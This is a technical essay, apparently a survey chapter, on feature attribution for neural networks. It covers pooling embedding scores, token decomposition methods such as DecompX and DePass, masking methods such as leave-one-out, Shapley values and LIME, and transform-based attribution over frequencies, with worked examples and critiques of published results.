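Dot products taken along a path give complete unit scores directly. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) score genetic variants in a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genotypes. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the model learns an embedding for each of these values. They move the embeddings along a path from another person's genotype to the patient's. At each small step, a variant's score grows by the dot product of the gradient and the movement of that variant's embedding. By the chain rule, these products sum over all variants to the change in output during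 the step, so the final scores sum to the output at the end of the path minus the output at its start. The proof holds for any continuous path, so it gives no basis for choosing among paths.

It also doesn't make the scores independent of the embedding as a whole. Niwarthana and colleagues point out that two networks can compute the same function of the genotypes and still produce different scores if they have learned different embeddings. The networks must agree at the values 0, 1 and 2, but they can behave differently along the path between those values. The same applies to words, since no text puts the model's input halfway between two embeddings. A change of axes leaves the scores unchanged only because it also preserves the model's behaviour between the words.

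### What a sum can hide

The argument for pooling with a norm is that positive and negative scores can cancel in a sum. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (3, −3). Multiplying them entry by entry gives 3 and −3, so the word scores 0. Replacing it with a word whose embedding is (2, 0) raises the first entry by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which changes the output by about 3 + 3 = 6. The model is very sensitive to the choice of word at this position, but the sum doesn't reflect that.

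The sum e · g estimates how the output changes if the embedding shrinks towards zero. The L2 norm of the gradient measures how fast the output changes if the embedding moves in the most effective direction. Here the norm is 4.24, so a step of length 0.1 can change the output by up to about 0.42. The norm may be more useful than the sum for deciding which words are worth replacing. But it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output, and the most effective direction may not lead to any real word.

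Taking a norm of the products is unreliable because the result depends on the choice of axes. In this example the L1 norm of the products is 6, which seems to reveal the hidden sensitivity. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the embedding becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −4.24). Both products are then 0, and so is every norm of them, although the gradient's length is still 4.24. An embedding has no fixed axes, so it makes little sense to say that its entries pull in opposite directions.

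This is different for inputs whose entries are meaningful on their own. If a packet has one entry per byte, an analyst may want to know that its header raised the alarm score by 0.4 and its content lowered it by 0.4. The sum of 0 hides this. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, as 0.4 and −0.4, lets the analyst recover both the sum and the L1 norm of 0.8.

For word embeddings, the sum of the products measures contribution better than their norm does, and the length of the raw gradient is a better measure of sensitivity. Using the norm of the products is defensible mainly when the individual axes have a meaning.

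### Carrying one vector per token through the network

A transformer mixes the tokens in every layer, so the final vector from which it computes its answer contains contributions from all of them. Some methods split every internal vector into one part per input token, pass the parts through the network, and turn them into numbers only at the end.

Older methods used a procedure called rollout, which reduced the parts to single numbers after each layer, often with a norm, and then combined those numbers across layers. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that this loses information. Suppose one token contributes (1, 0) to a vector and another contributes (0, 1). Both parts have length 1, but if the next layer uses only the first coordinate, the second token has no effect from there on. Rollout doesn't capture this difference because it has already discarded the directions.

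DecompX splits the vector at each position into parts, one for each input token, and keeps these parts as vectors through the layers. At the input, each position holds only its own token's embedding. Attention layers then form weighted averages over positions, and DecompX applies the weights from the ordinary run to each part separately. It treats normalisation similarly, using the scale of the whole vector for every part. Layers also add constants, called biases, that belong to no token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens according to how strongly their parts align with it, so that the scores add up to the model's output.

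The feed-forward layers are harder because their neurons are not linear. Suppose a neuron passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, and three tokens contribute 5, −2 and 0 to its total of 3. DecompX replaces the neuron's curve with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's total and output. The slope here is 3/3 = 1, so DecompX assigns 5, −2 and 0 of the neuron's output to the three tokens.

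Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the same general idea to large language models such as Llama, with attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their observed values. They divide a neuron's output differently. The softmax function converts the tokens' contributions to positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the output:

| Token | Contribution to the neuron's total | Received under DecompX | Received under DePass |
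|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2.977 |
| B | −2 | −2 | 0.003 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both columns add up to the neuron's output, so additivity is no reason to prefer either one. DecompX gives token B a negative contribution, whereas DePass gives it a small positive share. Softmax also gives a positive share to tokens that contributed nothing. If one token contributes 2 and 99 others contribute 0, the formula assigns 7 percent of the output to the token that activated the neuron and 93 percent to the rest.

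Neither approach can credit a token for switching a neuron off. If two tokens contribute 2 and −3, the neuron outputs zero and there is nothing to distribute, even though the second token prevented the first from having an effect. Both methods also hold the attention weights fixed, so they can't credit a token for redirecting attention. Their scores divide up the calculation that took place and do not predict what the model would do without the token.

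At the end, both methods let the model's own output layer do the pooling. DecompX sends the parts of the final vector through the classification head, the small network that produces the class scores. DePass takes the dot product of each part with the output layer's vector for the word in question:

score of token m = w · xₘ

Here w is the vector for the output word and xₘ is token m's part of the final vector. In one prompt from the DePass paper, "capital" scores 5.27 and "Berlin" scores 3.48 for the output "Germany". These scores can be positive or negative, and they sum to the output itself. In integrated gradients, completeness instead means that the scores sum to the output minus the output on a baseline.

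Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT, a 2018 model, by masking the tokens that each method ranked highest. On film-review sentences, masking DecompX's top tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.340 for integrated gradients and 0.416 for the best rollout method. Part of the lead over integrated gradients may be due to pooling. Modarressi and colleagues scored tokens for the gradient methods with an L2 norm, so the top of those rankings could include tokens that counted against the predicted class, and masking such tokens raises its probability. The last step also mattered in their ablation, where DecompX performed worse when they replaced the classification head with the norm of each final part than when they left out the feed-forward layers or the biases.

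In Llama-2-13b, a 2023 model, Hong and colleagues found that masking DePass's top tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking the top tokens from gradient and attention methods. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods were about equal. They also replaced the output vector w with a direction inside the model that separates true from false statements, to find the tokens in a misleading prompt that pushed the model towards falsehood. For Llama-2-7b on one set of factual prompts, false information reduced accuracy from 57.5 to 10.2 percent, and masking the tokens DePass selected raised it to 43.1 percent. An earlier method, which checks the internal vector at each position directly, reached 25.7 percent. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions were Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

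Storing a part for every token at every position takes a lot of memory. For 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, one layer's vectors contain about 4 million numbers, and splitting them raises that to about 4 billion. Abbasi and colleagues found that DecompX took 0.39 seconds for 40 tokens and 2.36 seconds for 512 tokens, and that it was slower than integrated gradients at 512.

Their own method, NormXLogit, avoids the split. A transformer already has one final vector at each token's position, though normally only one of these goes into the classification head. NormXLogit applies the head to all of them and multiplies each result by the length of the token's input embedding:

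score of token i = ‖eᵢ‖₂ · head(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the final vector at position i, and head(xᵢ) is the score the head gives the predicted class from this vector alone. The method uses the embedding's length because rarer and more informative words tend to have longer embeddings. Rotating the axes changes neither factor. The method takes one forward pass and about 0.36 seconds for any input from 40 to 512 tokens long, but the scores do not add up to the model's output.

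On Llama 2 with film-review sentences, removing NormXLogit's top tokens lowered the model's confidence by 0.341 on average, against 0.236 for gradient times input and 0.256 for a random ranking. Abbasi and colleagues pooled the gradient scores with an L1 norm, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for DecompX. The head's result alone also reached 0.341, so the embedding's length added nothing here. On BERT, including the length increased the drop from 0.364 to 0.423, while DecompX reached 0.574. NormXLogit did worse when Abbasi and colleagues kept only the top tokens, and they suggest that the tokens it selects depend on context that this test removes.

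A position's final vector also contains information the model has moved there from other tokens. Llama processes text from left to right, so in "not good" the vector for "good" can include the negation, while the vector for "not" contains nothing from "good". NormXLogit may then give "good" a strongly negative score. DecompX and DePass would still list the contribution of "not" separately, because they track where each part of the vector came from.

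## Masking whole units

Masking scores a unit directly, so there are no entry scores to pool. If one removes "good" from a text and reruns the model, the change in output is a score for the word. This works on closed models and on models without gradients, such as random forests.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same procedure to both vector entries and words. When they set single entries of 50-number word vectors to zero, one entry of the GloVe vectors dominated almost every task. That entry correlated with word frequency. After they removed it and retrained the model, a different entry became dominant. Such findings are useful for studying embeddings but don't explain a model's prediction for a particular sentence, so Li and colleagues erased whole words to study sentiment.

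### One switch per unit

Suppose an input has M units. An on/off vector z = (z₁, …, z_M) has one switch per unit, with 1 for a unit that stays and 0 for a unit that goes. A function h turns this vector back into an input that the model accepts, and returns the original input if all switches are 1. Combining h with the model F gives a function of the switches alone:

v(z) = F(h(z))

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write h with a subscript x because h is specific to the input x. For example, the vector (1, 0) stands for "not" when the input is "not good", but for something else when the input is different.

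If the model takes an array, h uses the indicator to find the switched-off units' entries and overwrites them. If the model takes text, h can edit the text directly, without an indicator. The replacement for a switched-off unit is a separate choice.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used on/off vectors in LIME, their method for explaining any classifier. For text, they gave each distinct word one entry, so turning off "good" removes both occurrences from "good food, good service".

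The function h must also return the same input every time it receives the same vector. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *bLIMEy* that LIME breaks this rule for tables of numbers. It divides each column into ranges and gives each range a switch. Switching off "duration between 2 and 7 seconds" doesn't determine a new duration, so LIME draws one at random. This random draw alone can make two explanations of the same prediction differ. Words don't have this problem if h always deletes them or always inserts the same replacement.

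### Leave-one-out

The simplest score compares the full input with the input minus one unit:

score of unit i = v(all units) − v(all units except i)

Suppose a classifier returns these probabilities that a text is positive:

| Words switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and "good" a score of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The scores sum to −0.9, although the two words together lower the output by only 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2.

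The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the two words. On its own, "not" changes the output by −0.1 and "good" changes it by +0.4, so without an interaction the output would rise by 0.3. It actually falls by 0.3, so the interaction contributes −0.6. Leave-one-out includes this −0.6 in both words' scores, because removing either word also removes the interaction.

The opposite error occurs when units can substitute for each other. If a text contains two insults and either one is enough for a verdict of "toxic", removing only one doesn't change the verdict. Both insults then score zero, even though the verdict depends entirely on them.

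Li and colleagues measured relative changes. If S is the negative log probability of the correct label and S₋ᵢ is its value without word i, the importance of the word is

(S₋ᵢ − S) / S

Their printed formula swaps the two terms in the numerator, which would reverse the signs of their results. Dividing by S also inflates the scores of words in texts that the model classifies with near certainty. If erasing a word cuts the probability of the correct label from 99 to 35 percent, the word scores about 104, the average score for "masterpiece" in one of their recurrent networks. A word that cuts the probability from 60 to 30 percent when erased scores only 1.4.

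Negative scores helped find errors. In the negatively labeled review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90. Erasing it moved the network's prediction much closer to the correct label, which suggests that the network had treated praise for one actor as praise for the film.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here, the players are units. One starts with all units switched off, switches them on one at a time and records how much each changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over all possible orders.

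| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | −0.3 |
| "good" first | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Average | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The averages sum to the total change of −0.3 because the contributions in each order do. Averaging splits the −0.6 from the interaction evenly between the two words, −0.3 each.

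The general formula groups together all orders in which the same set S of units comes before unit i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores must account for the whole output, which they call local accuracy and others call completeness. Second, a unit missing from the original input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination of units, its score must not fall. The proof assumes a fixed h, so two people who replace missing words differently can both compute correct Shapley values and get different scores.

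Leave-one-out can be the right method even though its scores don't add up. An editor who wants to know what happens if "good" is deleted needs the −0.2, since the deletion raises the output from 0.2 to 0.4. The Shapley value of 0.1 has a different sign because it also counts the effect of "good" without "not" in front of it, which doesn't occur in the original text. Shapley values are better for dividing the output among the words, and they sensibly give each of the two insults half of the total.

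### LIME

LIME estimates the scores with a regression:

1. Draw on/off vectors at random. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw how many units to keep, then which ones.
2. Turn each vector into an input with h and record the model's output.
3. Give each vector a weight that falls with its distance D from the full input, π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where the width σ determines how quickly it falls.
4. Fit a linear function g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z) · (v(z) − g(z))².

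The coefficient wᵢ is the score of unit i. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of units with Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients of those units.

"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training texts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who sees the three highlighted words can tell that the classifier relies on a coincidence in the training data.

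The attributions depend heavily on the weights in step 3. Suppose the sample contains each of the four versions of "not good" equally often. If all four have the same weight, the regression gives −0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "good", the same as the Shapley values. With the cosine distance between on/off vectors and a width of 0.25, the full text has a weight of 1, each single word about 0.25 and the empty text practically 0. The regression then fits the first three outputs, and its coefficients are the leave-one-out scores, −0.7 and −0.2. With more units the match is usually not exact, but the width still influences what LIME's coefficients measure.

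Even with equal weights, LIME's line can miss the output it is meant to explain. Here it predicts 0.35 for the full text instead of 0.2. Lundberg and Lee found weights that prevent this and always produce Shapley values:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

In this formula, s is the number of units switched on and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s units out of M. For the empty and the full input, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match both outputs exactly. In the example, this fixes w₀ at 0.5 and the sum of the coefficients at −0.3. Fitting the two remaining outputs as closely as possible then gives coefficients of −0.4 and 0.1. With four units, vectors with one or three units on have a weight of 0.25, and those with two on have 0.125. LIME's usual weights instead fall with distance from the full input.

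A linear function cannot represent an interaction, whatever its weights. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) explain a photograph that an image network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 percent. The two most important segments had LIME scores of 0.4 and 0.3. The probability was 77 percent with only the first segment visible and rose to 81 percent when the second was revealed. The scores imply a much larger increase. Users can detect such cases by checking how well the linear function predicts the outputs in the sample, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend.

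### From vector entries to units in FINER

Applied directly to a model's array, these methods switch each vector entry on or off separately. In FINER, He and colleagues adapt LIME, Shapley values and LEMNA (a variant of LIME for security classifiers) to draw random subsets of units instead. The regression and the averaging stay the same, since neither depends on what is being switched on or off.

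Masking whole units greatly reduces the number of model runs needed for exact Shapley values. VulDeePecker's array has 10,000 entries, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, while using 10 code tokens as units gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For the two malware classifiers, the version that masks individual entries ran out of memory. The exact calculation is still infeasible there with whole units, since an Android app can have around 10,000 functions, so He and colleagues used an approximation from the SHAP software library that works with groups of units.

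For LIME and LEMNA, masking whole units mainly reduces the work of fitting the regression. For Windows programs, the regression has around 1,000 coefficients to estimate instead of 360,000. The number of runs stays the same because He and colleagues set the sample size to 1,000 in advance. For Android apps, even the unit version has about ten times as many coefficients as samples, so many sets of scores fit the sample equally well, and the result depends partly on the regression's penalty on large coefficients.

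### Prompt features in Captum

Generative language models accept free text, so users can define units in the prompt. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces templates for this in Captum, Meta's attribution library. The user writes a prompt with gaps and lists the content of each gap and a replacement for it. Each gap is then one unit, whether it holds a word, a phrase or several sentences.

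Miglani and colleagues use an example prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, that ends with "His personal interests include". The units are the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Token units would work badly here because replacing only "Palm" produces a city that doesn't exist. The five units are not independent either. Changing "Dave" to "Sarah" but keeping "His" gives an odd prompt, so they suggest that users may want to replace the name and pronoun together, and the city and state together.

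The output under study was the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." By default, Captum measures its log probability, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Sampled Shapley values gave these scores:

| Unit | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
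| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

A probability cannot rise by 1.08, so the scores cannot be effects on the probability, although Miglani and colleagues describe them that way. On a natural log scale, a score of 1.08 means that "Palm Coast" made golf about 2.9 times as likely as the replacement did. The male name and pronoun both made golf more likely and cooking less likely, which Miglani and colleagues point out as a possible bias. These results come from only one prompt, and the three columns are not separate experiments because the model writes "cooking" after "golf" and "hiking".

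Masking larger units can answer different questions, such as how a whole example in the prompt affects the output. In a second example, the units were four labeled sample reviews, placed in the prompt to show the model how to classify a new review. The new review was clearly positive, yet all four samples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive". The largest reduction, −0.28, came from a sample that was itself positive. A score for each token would have made this harder to see.

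By default, Captum needs the probabilities of the output tokens but not gradients or weights, so a service that returns only text is not enough.

### Sentence scores from text alone

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts LIME to services of this kind. The method splits the prompt into sentences, deletes random subsets of them and sends each shortened prompt to the model. To explain one sentence of the original answer, it uses BERTScore to measure how much of that sentence's content survives in each new answer. BERTScore compares the words of two texts through their contextual embeddings, so it tolerates some paraphrasing. A Lasso regression then assigns a score to each sentence of the prompt.

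They tested the method on WikiBio, where each prompt lists about 15 facts about a person as separate sentences and the model has to write a short biography from them. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from 2024 that they queried as if they were closed. For each explanation, they ran the model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. A separate classifier judged how strongly each new answer supported the original sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the first result minus the second, so higher is better:

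| Source of the explanation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model itself, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words in prompt and answer | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

On Llama, a version of LIME that used log probabilities reached 0.149, and leave-one-out with log probabilities reached 0.123. LIME therefore did only slightly worse with text alone. Asking the model which sentences had influenced it gave the best result in the table for Gemma but worked poorly for Llama, so users can't rely on it.

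The test doesn't correct for the number of selected sentences, so a method that selected the whole prompt would do well. The biographies also repeat much of the prompt. When Rezaee and colleagues measured the log probability of the original sentence instead, simple word matching scored 0.725 on both models and text-only LIME scored 0.421. Good results on this task may not carry over to prompts that influence an answer without supplying its words.

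### The cost of repeated runs

The main objection to masking is the number of model runs. For a prompt of 300 words in 15 sentences, the methods need:

| Method | Runs for M units | Words as units | Sentences as units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | M + 1 | 301 | 16 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | at most 100(M − 1) + 2 | 29,902 | 1,402 |
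| Exact Shapley values | 2ᴹ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 32,768 |

Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute. Miglani and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which draws random orders and averages the changes. The estimate is correct on average, and the scores add up to the total change even after a single order, as in both rows of the "not good" example. A small sample can therefore divide the total inaccurately, and checking the sum won't reveal the error. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression with their weights needs fewer runs than random orders for similar accuracy.

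With coarser units, leave-one-out and Shapley values need fewer runs, and LIME gets more information for each score from the same number of runs. With 1,000 samples, LIME has about 3 runs per word but 67 per sentence. The scores are less detailed, though, because you can't tell from a sentence's score which word mattered.

Masking can still be expensive when the model is a paid service. Rezaee and colleagues' version of LIME caps the number of queries at 1,000, and a prompt with 15 sentences is enough to reach the cap. As an alternative, they train a small network, the interpreter in the table above, to predict which sentences matter. Training takes 20,000 queries and later explanations take none, so the interpreter uses fewer queries overall after 20 prompts at the cap. However, it has to be trained for each model and task, and its scores are predictions rather than measurements of what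 happened when a sentence was missing.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once. A smaller open model then computes how likely the original answer is after each masked prompt. Because the smaller model doesn't generate any text, each run takes less compute and avoids the randomness of newly written answers. In the paper's tests, gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers and Qwen-8B scored them.

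Picov and Goru compared random masks with leave-one-out on HotpotQA, a question set in which people marked the sentences that support each answer. They used F1, which is 1 if a method finds exactly the marked sentences. For texts of two or three sentences, random masks scored 0.927 and leave-one-out 0.848. For nine to eleven sentences, the scores were 0.455 and 0.272. Some of this lead may come from the set-up, since they chose the best of several settings on the same questions they report results for. The best settings also mostly include a factor equal to the number of units, although Picov and Goru describe the number of runs as growing only logarithmically with the number of units. For 11 sentences, their formula gives about 21 runs with a natural logarithm, while leave-one-out needs only 11 masked prompts.

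The more serious limitation is that these scores describe Qwen-8B. A sentence that makes the answer likely for Qwen-8B may not have influenced gpt-4o-mini's answer, and agreement with human markings can't show whether it did. A user can check the highest-ranked sentences by removing them from the prompt and querying gpt-4o-mini again, which takes only a few extra calls.

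## Re-expressing the model in the units of the explanation

Pooling and masking both assume that a unit is a block of vector entries, but much of what people look for in a signal doesn't correspond to such a block. A sound recording, for example, reaches a model as thousands of samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Every frequency in the recording, including the pitch of a voice, is spread across all of these samples, so an indicator can't separate the samples that belong to 200 hertz from those that belong to 300 hertz.

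Engineers handle this with a transform, a function T that turns the signal x into another description z = T(x), for example the strength and phase of each frequency. If an inverse T⁻¹ restores the signal, we can place it in front of the model F:

G(z) = F(T⁻¹(z))

G computes the same outputs as F and needs no retraining. Its inputs are frequencies, so an attribution method applied to G scores frequencies. The dot product for words came from the same step, with the one-hot vector as z.

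### One signal in two descriptions

Suppose a model takes a signal of two samples, x₁ and x₂, and subtracts the second from the first. For the signal (3, 1), the output is 2. We can also describe this signal by its mean m = 2 and its half-difference d = 1. The inverse is x₁ = m + d and x₂ = m − d, so the model becomes (m + d) − (m − d) = 2d.

| Description | Values | Model | Gradient | Gradient times input | Total |
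|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 3, 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Mean and half-difference | 2, 1 | 2d | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 |

Both explanations are correct, but the second is more useful because it shows that the output depends only on the change between the samples, not on the signal's overall level. If we add 100 to both samples, the output stays at 2, but the sample scores become 103 and −101. The scores for the mean and half-difference remain 0 and 2. Pooling the sample scores could not have produced these two scores, since adding 3 and −1 gives only the total.

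The totals agree because the transform is linear, as with rotated embeddings, but here the user picks axes that have a meaning.

### Placing the inverse before the model

Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, describe this approach in general form and call it TRIM. They add a mask M, a list of zeros and ones that selects which part of the description to score:

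TRIM(s) = attr(F ∘ T⁻¹; s), with s = M ⊙ T(x)

Here attr is any attribution method, F ∘ T⁻¹ applies the inverse transform T⁻¹ and then the model F, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If M has ones for a range of frequencies and zeros elsewhere, the result is the contribution of that frequency band.

When the inverse is exact, the quality of the scores depends entirely on the attribution method. Singh and colleagues simulated data in which one randomly chosen frequency determined the class, trained a network on it and checked whether each method ranked that frequency first. Integrated gradients failed in 4.2 percent of cases and SHAP in 4.0 percent. Contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of a selected part of the input from that of the rest as both pass through the network, failed in 0.4 percent.

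Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, insert the transform and its inverse as two extra layers before the model. The layers are "virtual" because together they leave the data unchanged. This set-up suits layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that starts from the output and, layer by layer, divides each neuron's score among the neurons that fed it. Anyone who already has scores for the samples only needs to take them back one more step. If the inverse builds each sample as xₙ = Σₖ wₙₖzₖ, and the sample has the score aₙ, then

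score of zₖ = Σₙ (wₙₖ zₖ / xₙ) · aₙ

Each component receives a share of a sample's score in proportion to what it contributed to that sample. In the example, the first sample is 3 = 2 + 1, so its score of 3 splits into 2 for the mean and 1 for the half-difference. The second sample is 1 = 2 − 1, so its score of −1 splits into −2 and 1. The scores sum to 0 for the mean and 2 for the half-difference, as before.

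Dividing by xₙ can give wrong scores when a sample is zero. For the signal (2, 0), the mean and half-difference are both 1, and their scores should again be 0 and 2. But the second sample and its score are both 0, so division can't recover the gradient, and the formula gives 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. Vielhaben and colleagues treat 0/0 as 0 and add a small constant to the denominator, but neither restores the lost gradient. Zeros are common in practice, and Vielhaben and colleagues pad their own audio recordings with them. Applying gradient times input or integrated gradients directly to G avoids the division.

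Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, do this for integrated gradients and call the result cross-domain integrated gradients. Their main addition concerns complex numbers. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, describes each frequency by a complex number with a real part p and an imaginary part q, and the original method accepts only real inputs. Their definition amounts to adding two ordinary scores:

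score of frequency k = (pₖ − pₖ′) · average of ∂G/∂pₖ + (qₖ − qₖ′) · average of ∂G/∂qₖ

The averages run along the straight line from the baseline's description, marked by primes, to the input's. Completeness still holds.

For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues show that this is equivalent to passing ordinary integrated gradients scores through a virtual inspection layer. A straight line between two sets of frequencies is also a straight line between the corresponding signals, so both calculations use the same gradients. With a non-linear transform, a straight line in the new description becomes a curve in the original one, so the model receives different inputs than it would with ordinary integrated gradients. Programmers who copy the compact Fourier formula from Vielhaben and colleagues' paper will get a sign wrong, because it subtracts each frequency's phase, while the paper's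 own definitions require adding it, as Kechris and colleagues do.

Kechris and colleagues also worked out one case by hand, a network with one filter, a ReLU and an average. A pure tone of amplitude a gets the score ab/π, where b is how strongly the filter amplifies that tone. This score matches what the network does, whereas the scores for the tone's individual samples only rise and fall periodically.

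### What the new units reveal

Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to report which of four frequencies a synthetic signal contained. LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input each placed 94 percent of the positive score on the relevant frequencies, compared with 51 percent for the plain gradient. Strong noise lowered these figures to 80 and 46 percent. The scores were spread almost evenly when assigned to the signal's time samples instead of its frequencies.

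They then trained a classifier of spoken digits on recordings in which only the zeros had added noise. It learned to use the noise as a shortcut and labelled 98 percent of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. This was only faintly visible in the sample scores, which showed that the silent stretches before and after the word influenced the model's predictions. The frequency scores were concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

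A third network sorted heartbeats into five classes with 95.3 percent accuracy. For 44.3 percent of the test beats, the highest score went to frequency zero, the mean of the signal. Cardiologists look at the shape of the beat instead, so Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a shortcut here too. The evidence is weaker than for the digits, because they did not plant this shortcut. A baseline of zero also credits the mean with the signal's entire offset from zero. Shifting the beats up or down without changing their shape would test the conclusion directly.

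Singh and colleagues tested whether a network that estimated the density of matter in the universe from simulated mass maps had learned the simulation's artefacts as a shortcut. The attribution scores peaked at intermediate frequencies and fell towards the finest details, where the simulations lose accuracy. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the network uses real physical structure.

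Kechris and colleagues studied a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In a recording where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the scores were concentrated at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, with an error of 27 beats per minute, they were concentrated at frequencies unrelated to the heart. Across 15 people, deleting the top 3 percent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3 percent of samples changed it by 10.

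Part of that gap comes from the units. A heartbeat occupies only a few frequencies, so removing 3 percent of the frequencies can remove the whole pulse, while removing 3 percent of the samples cannot. Deleting randomly chosen frequencies changed the estimate by only 9 beats, which is better evidence for the scores than the gap is.

The same method can score sources instead of frequencies. Each electrode on the scalp records a mixture of brain activity, muscle movement and electrical noise, and independent component analysis separates the mixture into statistically independent components. Kechris and colleagues scored these components for a seizure detector. When they kept only the top-scoring component, the predicted probability of a seizure changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when they kept a random one.

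### Choosing a transform

A score for each frequency doesn't show when the frequency occurred. Transforms that cut the signal into windows and compute the frequencies in each one do show this, but they blur neighbouring frequencies. In Vielhaben and colleagues' synthetic test, the share of positive score on the right frequencies fell from 94 to 80 percent with windows half the signal's length, and to 36 percent with windows a tenth of its length, even though the network was the same.

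*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) uses virtual inspection layers to explain patterns that a network has learned across a whole dataset, rather than single predictions. It groups the network's internal activations into clusters, called concepts. For each concept, it computes a presence score ρ that rises when the activations resemble that cluster more than the others. It then takes the gradient of ρ, rather than of the model's output, back through the inverse Fourier transform. The score of a frequency with value zₖ measures how much ρ changes as the power at that frequency grows with its phase fixed. CENDRe keeps only the positive scores.

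On synthetic signals with planted frequency bands, the masks over time showed no readable pattern, but the masks over frequency picked out the bands, though imperfectly. Average agreement with the planted features was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 in a similar test with shapes planted in time.

Holzapfel and colleagues also displayed the same two concepts with several transforms. One concept belonged to a planted band at 170 to 175 hertz. The plain Fourier transform revealed it in only one of the two displayed signals that contained the band. A windowed version revealed it in both and showed that it was active only at isolated moments. A wavelet transform, which uses wider bands at higher frequencies, also showed the timing, but its top band ran from 100 to 200 hertz, too wide to isolate the planted band. Holzapfel and colleagues left out the continuous wavelet transform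 because, unlike the transforms they used, it has no exact inverse.

Benchmarks don't settle which transform to use either, since Kechris and colleagues found that the best one varied across five datasets. They warn that an unsuitable transform can produce an explanation that looks clean but is misleading.

### Keeping what the description leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that many descriptions are useful because they discard detail, which also means they have no inverse. For example, the statistics of a flow do not determine its packets, and the mean of two samples does not determine the samples.

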